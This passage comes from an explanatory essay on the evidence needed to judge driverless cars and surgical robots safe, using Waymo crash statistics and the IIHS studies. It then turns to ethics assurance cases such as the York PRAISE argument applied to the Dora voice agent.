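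The US death rate has barely changed. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the required distance at 272 million miles. *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (NHTSA, 2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. The 2025 figure is the better guide because the first quarter tends to have a lower rate than the full year.

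Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance required if there were no deaths. But an Arizona news article, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a federal report from September 2025 of a motorcyclist who died after he ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, which drove off. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the US rate counts deaths regardless of fault. Counting one death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles.

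Even if a fleet of autonomous cars drove 272 million miles without a death, that would show only that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means almost 9 billion miles of driving. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter and would need more than forty years at that pace.

### The largest driverless fleet

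Injuries are common enough to measure over much shorter distances. In September, Waymo published results for Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The approximate figures below are calculated from the published rates and differences.

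| Crashes with an injury | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 182 | about 1,023 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Involving a pedestrian | about 6 | about 92 | 93% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |

Waymo also reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The smallest reduction, 48%, is in rear-end crashes, where a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

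Waymo produced these results itself, and the human column is an estimate. Waymo says it bases the estimate on police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The figures for serious injuries don't include this correction.

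### A count by the insurers' institute

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. It covers crashes from July 2021 to the end of 2024, when federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. People report only about half their crashes, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving various companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name.

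The analysis included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

The judgement about reporting is subjective, and the police had been involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers left out. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, counting the crashes with police involvement would add about 49 to the 64 and shrink the reduction to 44%.

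The choice of human benchmark matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes, so both comparisons show large reductions, 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by theirs. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

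Teoh and colleagues found too few crashes to show whether autonomous cars are safer than human drivers for people outside the car. They found one relevant crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four, and three with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict. Each result is consistent with autonomous cars being either much safer or more dangerous than human drivers. There were also no deaths, but a fleet with the local human rate of fatal crashes would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

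Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions for this otherwise independent analysis. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that such descriptions can mislead. He used a language model to extract facts from the crash descriptions filed by all reporting companies. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text, even though he had instructed it to rely on the contact alone. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, which may have protected them from this error, but the accounts they read were also one-sided.

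Jang's own comparison covers only the kinds of crashes that occur, so it doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. This supports the claim that they rarely run into others, but it can't show how often they crash.

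Jang also found that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures somebody. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which is a real benefit, but Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic could reduce or reverse it. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If half of all Waymo's miles are empty, it has 1.34 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger. That is about 64% below the human benchmark, compared with 82% when empty miles are counted too.

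### Old cars, easy streets and new software

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect that Waymo's advantage comes mostly from good automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on today's streets, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers drive.

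Insurance claims provide a partial answer. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims from human drivers, including a separate group whose cars were the newest and had modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the difference. However, Waymo helped to write this study too.

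Another concern, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that the cars face easier conditions because they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmarks also leave out freeways, which makes the comparison fairer. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' analysis were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. They had no mileage by speed limit and could not correct for this, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from slower streets. The results also may not apply in Madrid, where Waymo hopes to take passengers in 2027.

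Waymo also updates its software during the count, so most of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Subtracting the totals through March 2026 from those through June leaves about 25 injury crashes in the latest 50 million miles. The benchmark rate would give about 160, so this is 84% fewer. Unless Waymo revised the earlier figures, its recent versions are doing at least as well as the old ones.

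But good overall figures can hide a particular fault. Waymo's injury figures were excellent even while its cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses, because those violations had caused no known collisions. Koopman warns, according to Infobae, that safety dashboards can serve as publicity and understate rare situations. Regulators need to count violations and near misses as well as injuries.

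They also need figures from other companies, because Waymo's results aren't evidence that a Tesla robotaxi is safe. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its competitors' crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

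### Why surgery can't count miles

A hospital that performs an operation 200 times a year needs five years to reach 1,000. Many hospitals could pool their results, and Yee and colleagues cite about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. But surgeons controlled those robots by hand, so we can learn little from those procedures about how well a learned policy would perform.

Patients also differ more than journeys along the same street. If one in ten has unusual anatomy, it takes 10,000 operations to include 1,000 such patients. A hospital could avoid this problem by giving the robot only straightforward cases, but that would make the robot's results look better than a surgeon's. To prevent this, researchers have to assign patients to the robot or a surgeon at random, which requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between complication rates of 2%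 and 3%, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group.

Some harm also takes days or years to appear. A car crash is usually obvious at once, but a join in the bowel may leak several days after surgery, and a cancer that the robot failed to remove completely may take years to return. By then the manufacturer will probably have replaced the software, so the results will apply to a version that hospitals no longer use.

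### From the bench to the first patients

The IDEAL framework sets out five stages for evaluating new surgical techniques: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. The patient numbers below are illustrative, and the last column gives the upper bound from the formula.

| Stage | What happens | Patients so far | Serious injury rate still possible if nobody has had one |
|---|---|---|---|
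| 0. Before patients | Tests in simulators, on cadavers and in animals | 0 | No bound |
| 1. Idea | One team treats the first patients | 5 | 45% |
| 2a. Development | The team refines the technique | 30 | 9.5% |
| 2b. Exploration | Several hospitals settle on one version and learn to use it | 200 | 1.5% |
| 3. Assessment | A trial compares it with standard surgery, usually at random | 1,000 | 0.3% |
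| 4. Long-term study | A register follows everyday use | 10,000 | 0.03% |

Learned surgical policies are still at stage 0. Their first patients will face a risk that can't be estimated from earlier human results, so they must be protected by having a surgeon at the table and by choosing an operation in which she can repair a mistake. Starting with a cut close to a major artery would be reckless, however well the robot had done in pigs.

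The framework assumes that a technique stops changing before the large trial, but engineers can retrain a learned policy overnight. A hospital should therefore freeze the version it tests. A new version needn't always start again with five patients, but someone should have to explain why the old results still apply. A change to how the robot cuts needs much more justification than a change to its display.

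Before a robot operates on its first patient, simulation can repeat a rare bleed a thousand times, which would be unethical in animals and impossible to arrange in people. It also lets engineers compare designs cheaply and reject dangerous ones that score well on recordings. Yee and colleagues did this, but they used the simulator only to choose between designs, because success in simulation does not reliably predict success on real soft tissue.

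A million simulated operations without an injury would limit the failure rate to three in a million, but only in the simulator. A clip won't slip off a swollen duct in the simulator if its designers never imagined that it could. Success in simulation therefore justifies at most a cautious move to the next stage, though a serious failure is a good reason not to proceed.

### Safe enough for whom?

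Suppose a regulator had perfect data. It would still have to decide what to compare the machine with.

The lowest standard in common use is the average driver. Teoh and colleagues consider it a useful baseline but note that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Most people would expect a hired driver to be more than slightly better than average.

A careful driver is a better standard but harder to measure. By Waymo's figures, a careful driver would have to avoid more than four-fifths of the average driver's injury crashes, including those other people cause, to do better than Waymo's cars. That would be hard, so the cars may well meet this standard for injuries overall. They can still fall short in particular situations, as they did with the school buses.

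Even a fleet that easily beat the average could make pedestrians worse off, just as the fleet in the careful-driver example injured more children. In another invented city, human drivers kill 40 people a year, and a driverless fleet then replaces them:

| Deaths in a year | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 30 | 6 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 20 |

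Autonomous cars could halve total deaths but raise pedestrian deaths by 40%. This might happen if the cars were excellent at avoiding one another but slow to detect people in dark clothes. Someone who both rides and walks may still be safer overall, but a person who only walks would face more danger for other people's benefit.

This fleet would fail a rule that no group may be made worse off. The rule resembles the priority that the Munich planner gives to whoever could suffer the greatest harm, applied to a whole city. But enforcing it would mean 20 more deaths a year, which is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness.

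The regulator usually has other options, such as requiring the cars to drive more slowly after dark or keeping them off streets with many pedestrians until the company has fixed the fault. It would have to choose between the two columns only if no such measure worked, and even then it should not let the company treat the lower total as proof that nothing is wrong. Waymo's own figures show no sign of a shift in injuries toward pedestrians, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell more than the average. Outside researchers should check this as soon as they have data from enough miles.

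A surgical robot should be compared with the treatment the patient could otherwise get. A robot that is slightly worse than the best surgeons might be a poor choice in a city hospital but a good one where the nearest surgeon is a day's journey away.

### The cost of waiting

Demanding too much evidence can also lead to deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads last year. Suppose driverless cars could do a tenth of all driving, spread evenly, with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. They would prevent about 730 deaths a year, so a five-year delay to perfect them would result in about 3,700 more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled this choice in much more detail. In most of their scenarios, introducing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers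 saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state highway safety offices, also complains of a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record. He is right that a crash does not become more acceptable because a person caused it.

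But the argument assumes that the cars are safer, which the evidence is supposed to establish. If their death rate were 20% higher instead, the same rollout would cause 730 extra deaths a year. Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer in terms of injuries, but the evidence on deaths is still limited. For companies that publish no mileage, there is almost no evidence.

There are also other ways to save those lives. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, over three times the yearly saving in the example. A city can lower speeds or build safer crossings without waiting for driverless cars. Launching them too early can also cause delay. Teoh and colleagues note that one notorious crash at Uber, and later one at Cruise, was enough to damage public confidence and end the company's driverless programme.

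The case for early deployment is strongest when a company expands in steps small enough that a fault would show up before it hurt many people. A regulator could base the size of each step on the latest upper bound on serious injuries, and agree beforehand what would halt the expansion, such as repeated violations near schools. Requiring proof about deaths before allowing any cars would be self-defeating, because only a large fleet can provide that proof.

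Delaying surgical robots does the most harm where patients have no surgeon. Some of these patients may reasonably accept a robot with a short record, but they need to know how short it is, because even a robot that fails one patient in three can succeed with all of its first eight.

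## Can ethical acceptability be assured in the way safety is?

Somebody has to explain why evidence such as crash rates, simulator runs and surveys of nurses justifies letting a particular machine work in a particular place. Safety engineers set out that explanation as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. If the property is safety, they call it a safety case. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the same method to argue that a machine is ethically acceptable.

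### From one claim to the evidence

An engineer starts with the claim she wants others to accept, along with the setting in which it is supposed to hold. She splits it into smaller claims until she can support each one with a test, a record or an analysis, and she writes down whatever she has had to assume. For a feeding robot, a very short version might look like this:

- Top claim: the robot is acceptably safe for feeding adults who can swallow normally and turn their heads, in a care home where a carer can arrive within a minute.
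  - Claim 1: the spoon never presses hard enough to injure the mouth. Evidence: force measurements on a dummy head.
  - Claim 2: the spoon withdraws when the person coughs or turns away. Evidence: 600 staged coughs and head turns without a failure.
  - Claim 3: the food is never hot enough to burn. Evidence: tests of the robot's thermometer.
  - Claim 4: a carer arrives in time if the person chokes. Evidence: unannounced drills on every shift.
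  - Assumption: staff have checked each resident's swallowing within the past month.

A real safety case is far longer, but even this one shows how such an argument can fail. If a resident has a stroke and can no longer turn her head, the top claim no longer covers her, even though the robot and its test results haven't changed. If a carer takes four minutes to arrive in a night drill, claim 4 is false, and good force measurements can't make up for it. Even after 600 successes, the failure rate could be as high as 0.5%. An assurance case therefore gives reasons to believe the top claim rather than proof of it, and new evidence can defeat those reasons.

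Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims, evidence and assumptions each have their own shape, and arrows show what supports what.

### Who already has to write one

British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing among the other industries that use them. In medicine, the FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps, which push drugs into a patient's vein.

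The car standard ISO 26262 requires a safety case for a vehicle's electronics. It deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, but an automated car can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was not designed to allow for pedestrians away from crossings. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case for the automated vehicle as a whole. It lists topics that the safety case must address, but it sets no maximum crash rate. Koopman, who criticised Cruise and Waymo over their crashes and violations, led the drafting. Companies can ignore UL 4600 unless a regulator or customer insists on it.

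The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving and plans to vote on it in June 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, open their safety management to an audit and monitor their cars on the road. Even on that timetable, the regulation would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, and only in countries that apply it.

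### The choice a safety case can hide

British law requires companies to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander point out that several designs for the same car may all meet that requirement while exposing different people to danger. For example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but also makes the car brake for objects that aren't there, which endangers the people inside and behind it.

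Fairness in dividing risk between pedestrians and passengers can mean reducing both groups' risks by the same amount or bringing them to the same level. Suppose pedestrians face 10 units of risk and passengers face 4, and engineers can remove 6 units in total. If they reduce both risks by the same amount, pedestrians are left with 7 and passengers with 1. If they bring both risks to the same level, each group is left with 4. The total is 8 either way, so readers of a safety case that reports only the total can't tell which policy the company chose.

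Menon and Alexander say that developers owe the public an explanation of such a choice but have had no established way to record the ethical reasons for it. They therefore adapt four principles from British defence standards. A developer must define its ethical requirements, preserve their intent as engineers turn them into a detailed design, show that the finished car meets them, and find and correct any new behaviour that conflicts with them. The last principle would have applied when a software release led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

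However, Menon and Alexander let the developer choose the ethical requirements, as long as they comply with human rights law. A company could satisfy all four principles by deciding to put its passengers first, building the car accordingly and publishing that decision, which would inform cyclists but not make them safer.

### The York argument, step by step

Porter and colleagues' top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They support this claim with the four principles of medical ethics and illustrate each principle with an imagined robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station.

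The team making the argument starts with beneficence. It lists everyone who stands to gain, such as passengers, pedestrians, the operator and the city council. For each benefit, it has to establish what kind it is, how likely it is, how much it matters to those who would receive it, and how somebody will check that it lasts. General optimism about the future of transport isn't enough. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

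The team then does the same for harms, giving the severity of each. These include injuries, passengers' anxiety, the filming of residents and the loss of taxi drivers' work. Because almost every activity carries some risk, the team claims only that the service causes no *unjustified* harm.

The argument about human autonomy covers people close enough to the machine for it to constrain them. The machine must not pressure or deceive them, and it should respond to facts they would consider important. For example, a woman riding alone at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. People should also be able to consent or opt out, and to stop the machine or get away from it. Where individuals can't consent, Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent on their behalf. That is a large concession for driverless cars, because pedestrians can't consent and a regulator's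 permission is a weak substitute.

These three arguments each produce a table showing which groups gain, bear risk or lose some control. The justice argument, which Porter and colleagues rank above the others, combines the tables. The team first looks for three unacceptable situations:

- a group bears risk and gets nothing in return;
- a group gets very little and receives no compensation for its risk;
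- a group close to the machine has its autonomy unduly constrained.

If the team can't remove these by changing the machine, its surroundings or how people use it, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the machine. The team must also check that the service doesn't entrench inequalities, for example because wheelchair users can't board the cars or poorer residents have to go further for affordable transport.

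Finally, the team and representatives of the affected groups repeatedly compare their judgements about the plan with ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Philosophers call the result a reflective equilibrium. For the robotaxis, agreement might depend on retraining the taxi drivers, or on publishing air-quality readings and reviewing the service if the air gets worse.

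Transparency supports the other four arguments, since nobody can check a claim without information about the machine and the decisions behind it. Porter and colleagues borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's standards for good conversation, which require what is said to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. Cruise's briefings after the San Francisco crash would have failed these standards, because officials saw a video over a bad connection and nobody told them that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

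### Could anyone reasonably object?

The aim is to show that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to use the machine. This test comes from the social-contract tradition in philosophy, in which an arrangement is justified if free and equal people would agree to it. Whether people actually object or agree doesn't settle the question, because a taxi firm might object only to keep its monopoly, and residents might accept a bad arrangement because nobody told them about the risks.

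John Rawls would have people choose without knowing which position they will occupy, so that nobody can favour passengers just because they expect to be one. Porter and colleagues doubt that real people can reason this way in a meeting. They prefer T. M. Scanlon's idea that everyone should look for terms that others with the same aim could not reject. They also want the most vulnerable groups to be represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the most powerful participants from taking over.

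The test is more protective than a count of total harm, but it can be hard to apply. In the invented city where a driverless fleet halves road deaths, pedestrian deaths rise from 10 to 14. Someone who only walks bears more risk and gets no safety benefit, so she has good reason to reject the fleet. But rejecting it would mean 24 more deaths a year among people in vehicles, who have good reason to object to that. Porter and colleagues' first rule favours the pedestrian unless the company gives her something in return, and it's hard to see what would compensate her for a greater chance of being killed. The company's best answer would be to fix the cars so that neither group has to accept more deaths for the other's benefit.

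### A robot that clips and cuts

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to clip and cut the duct and artery during gallbladder removals, with a surgeon standing by. The most relevant machine so far is SRT-H, which did this on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The table applies the York argument to such a robot and shows how much of it anyone could support in late 2026.

| Part of the argument | What the team must show | Evidence |
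|---|---|---|
| Benefit to patients | Fewer injuries or a quicker recovery than with a surgeon alone | Empty |
| Benefit to staff | Less tiring work, or more attention for the rest of the operation | Empty |
| Benefit to people without access to surgery | More operations, at a price their hospitals can pay | Empty |
| Risk of cutting the wrong tube | A rate no higher than surgeons' | Weak: eight successes, all with ordinary anatomy and tubes that people had already separated |
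| Risk of bleeding | The robot or the surgeon controls it in time | Empty: the organs could not bleed |
| Risk during a takeover | The surgeon can take over halfway through a cut | Empty: in the rabbit study, the one takeover came before any cutting |
| The patient's consent | She understands what the robot will do and can choose a surgeon instead | Empty, though a hospital could start testing this now |
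| The surgeon's control | She can tell what the robot will do next and stop it | Partial: the robot puts its next step into words |
| The surgeon's freedom | She can decline to use the robot without a penalty | Empty |
| Fair distribution | No group bears risk without a fair return | Nobody can judge this until the other rows are filled |

Only two rows contain any evidence, and both concern how the machine works rather than how it affects people. The row on cutting the wrong tube would take the longest to fill, because surgeons injure the bile duct in only a few of every thousand keyhole gallbladder removals. The hospital would need well over a thousand robotic operations to show that the robot is no worse.

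Using the robot raises a problem of justice even before the data exist. A surgeon could already do this step for the first patients, so the robot would expose them to an unknown extra risk, while most of the benefit would go to later patients and the manufacturer. The first patients might still volunteer, as people do for other trials, provided nobody tells them that the robot is being used for their benefit. The hospital could reduce the unfairness, but not remove it, by promising lifelong treatment for any injury.

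The robot might spare theatre staff some repetitive work. But trainees would get less practice at clipping and cutting, and in ten years they would be the surgeons expected to take over when the robot fails.

People without access to surgery would gain nothing from this robot, although helping them is often the best argument for building one. A surgeon has to separate the duct from the artery before the robot can begin, so it is useful only in a hospital that already has a surgeon. The manufacturer could still list "wider access" as a benefit, but under the York rules it would have to say how likely that is and produce evidence. It would be worse if the company held its early trials in a poor region and then sold the finished robot only to rich hospitals, because the benefit would go to people other than those who took the risk.

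*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of ethical reasoning with the technical evidence. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper joins the ethics argument to a safety argument about the whole system, including its users and surroundings, and to an argument about the machine-learning component, including its training data and tests.

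The gallbladder robot shows why it is useful to link the arguments. Its developers left out about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was unusual. An engineer responsible only for the training data might record this as routine cleaning. For the system safety argument, the exclusion means that the robot needs some way to recognise a branching artery and stop, or that a surgeon must check for one first. For the justice argument, it means that patients with unusual anatomy either face a higher risk than other patients or go without any benefit the robot brings. With the arguments linked, someone who questions the robot's fairness can trace the problem back to the excluded organs.

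### Dora on the telephone

The University of York's web page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* lists only one example of the argument in use, a voice agent called Dora made by the company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients, most often after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and refers anyone who may have a problem. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it by 2023. Dora doesn't touch anyone, so it is a less demanding test of the argument than a surgical robot would be.

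In one study, Dora identified 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist thought needed attention, and correctly cleared 86% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients needed attention, it would miss 6 of them and refer 126 people unnecessarily.

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied the York argument to Dora in four workshops. The paper's six authors took part, three from York and three from Ufonia, and two other people were involved early on. The group found that the risks to patients, hospitals and the company had received much more thought than the risks to clinicians.

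A clinician whose routine calls go to Dora may have more time for other patients, or she may spend the whole day on difficult cases and burn out sooner. Trainees lose simple calls they could have learned from. Because the hospital decides to use Dora, a clinician may have to answer for the mistakes of a system she didn't choose, another example of the moral crumple zone. The workshops also exposed a conflict between supervision and efficiency, because Dora can call 80 patients at the same time and no clinician can step into that many conversations.

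Some patients may also get a worse service, including those who speak little English, have complicated needs or dislike the telephone. But Kaas and colleagues noted that patients who couldn't use Dora might benefit from the extra time it gave clinicians. At one cataract service, the average time to follow-up was six weeks before Dora arrived, and the target afterwards was three to four.

The group made several sensible and fairly cheap suggestions. Patients could choose to have a human call them, and they would have a number to ring with concerns. Some of the savings would be spent on staff, and it would be made clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

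Workshop participants couldn't settle whether Dora *unduly* constrains clinicians. NHS staff already follow many protocols they had no say in, so it is unclear what to compare Dora's constraints with. Participants also couldn't find a common scale for a patient's convenience and a trainee's lost practice. They found that most patients would have no reason to object, but patient representatives and frontline clinicians had not yet joined the discussions, and nobody had asked the patients. This is a serious gap in a method that depends on what the affected people could accept. Kaas and colleagues call their results interim and say that both groups should take part next.

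### How such arguments go wrong

A developer who writes the argument usually trusts the machine already. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the exercise as paperwork.

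Independent challenge is the obvious remedy, but it can fail. The Nimrod review found that the independent adviser had approved the aircraft's safety case without properly reading it. A challenger therefore needs enough time, access to the raw data, and no reason to fear losing the contract by refusing approval.

Another remedy is to make authors argue against their own case. Hawkins's method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* has them look for ways in which a system may not be safe. The gallbladder team, for instance, could write the best case for leaving the robot out, which is that surgeons already do this step well and the robot adds equipment that can fail while the patient is open. The team would then have to answer that objection or print it unanswered. This may help most with ethical claims, because it is easier to persuade yourself that patients "feel respected" than that a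 spoon presses with less than five newtons.

The Dora workshops are mixed evidence for the worry about confirmation. Ufonia's staff helped produce findings that were awkward for their own product. But much of the remedial work fell to hospitals and lawmakers, and the group did not conclude that anyone should stop using Dora in the meantime.

A diagram can also make a weak argument look strong, because a claim based on a hunch gets the same box as one based on a large trial. Suppose a top claim needs five independent smaller claims to be true. If four are 95% certain and the fifth is 60% certain, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49%. A reader who sees five identical boxes would probably guess much higher. Writing a confidence level in each box would help, but nobody knows how to calculate one for a claim such as "this constraint on her autonomy is not undue".

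Porter and colleagues admit that the lack of agreed measures is the main practical limitation of their method. They suggest recording the uncertainty in the tables and considering it in the final discussion. This leaves the participants to decide how much an unmeasured harm should count, and they may disagree because their values differ rather than because they lack information. For example, one patient would accept a slightly higher risk to have a human hold the instruments, and another wouldn't. A hospital can sometimes offer both options, but a city can't keep driverless cars away from only the pedestrians who object, so somebody has to decide which objections are reasonable. Publishing the rejected objections, with the reasons for rejecting them, would be fairer than reporting a consensus.

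There is very little evidence that any of these remedies work for ethical arguments. Porter and colleagues say their method will count as effective if people can use it in practice, if it reveals issues that other methods miss, and if it leads to changes that make a system's effects fairer. The Dora workshops showed that people can use it. They also revealed neglected issues, but the method wasn't compared with another, and a short discussion with a few nurses might have revealed the same ones. The workshops produced proposals for changes, but Kaas and colleagues don't report that anyone carried them out.

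Even the effect of safety cases, which have a much longer history, is hard to separate from that of the reforms that came with them. After Piper Alpha, oil companies got a new regulator and new safety rules as well as a duty to write safety cases.

The best-supported remedy is to keep checking the argument while the machine is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises recent safety cases for the most advanced AI systems because they are rarely rechecked during use, whereas older industries use a safety case throughout a system's life. But monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the results. The Austin school district's records showed that Waymo's software repair had not ended the school-bus violations, but the cars stayed on the road at school times.

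Ethical harms are harder to monitor than safety failures because they seldom leave a record. A feeding robot can hurry someone through lunch, for example, without anything recording it. A care home would have to ask its residents about the robot regularly, in private and without the manufacturer present. It would also have to decide before the robot arrives which answers would lead it to return the robot.
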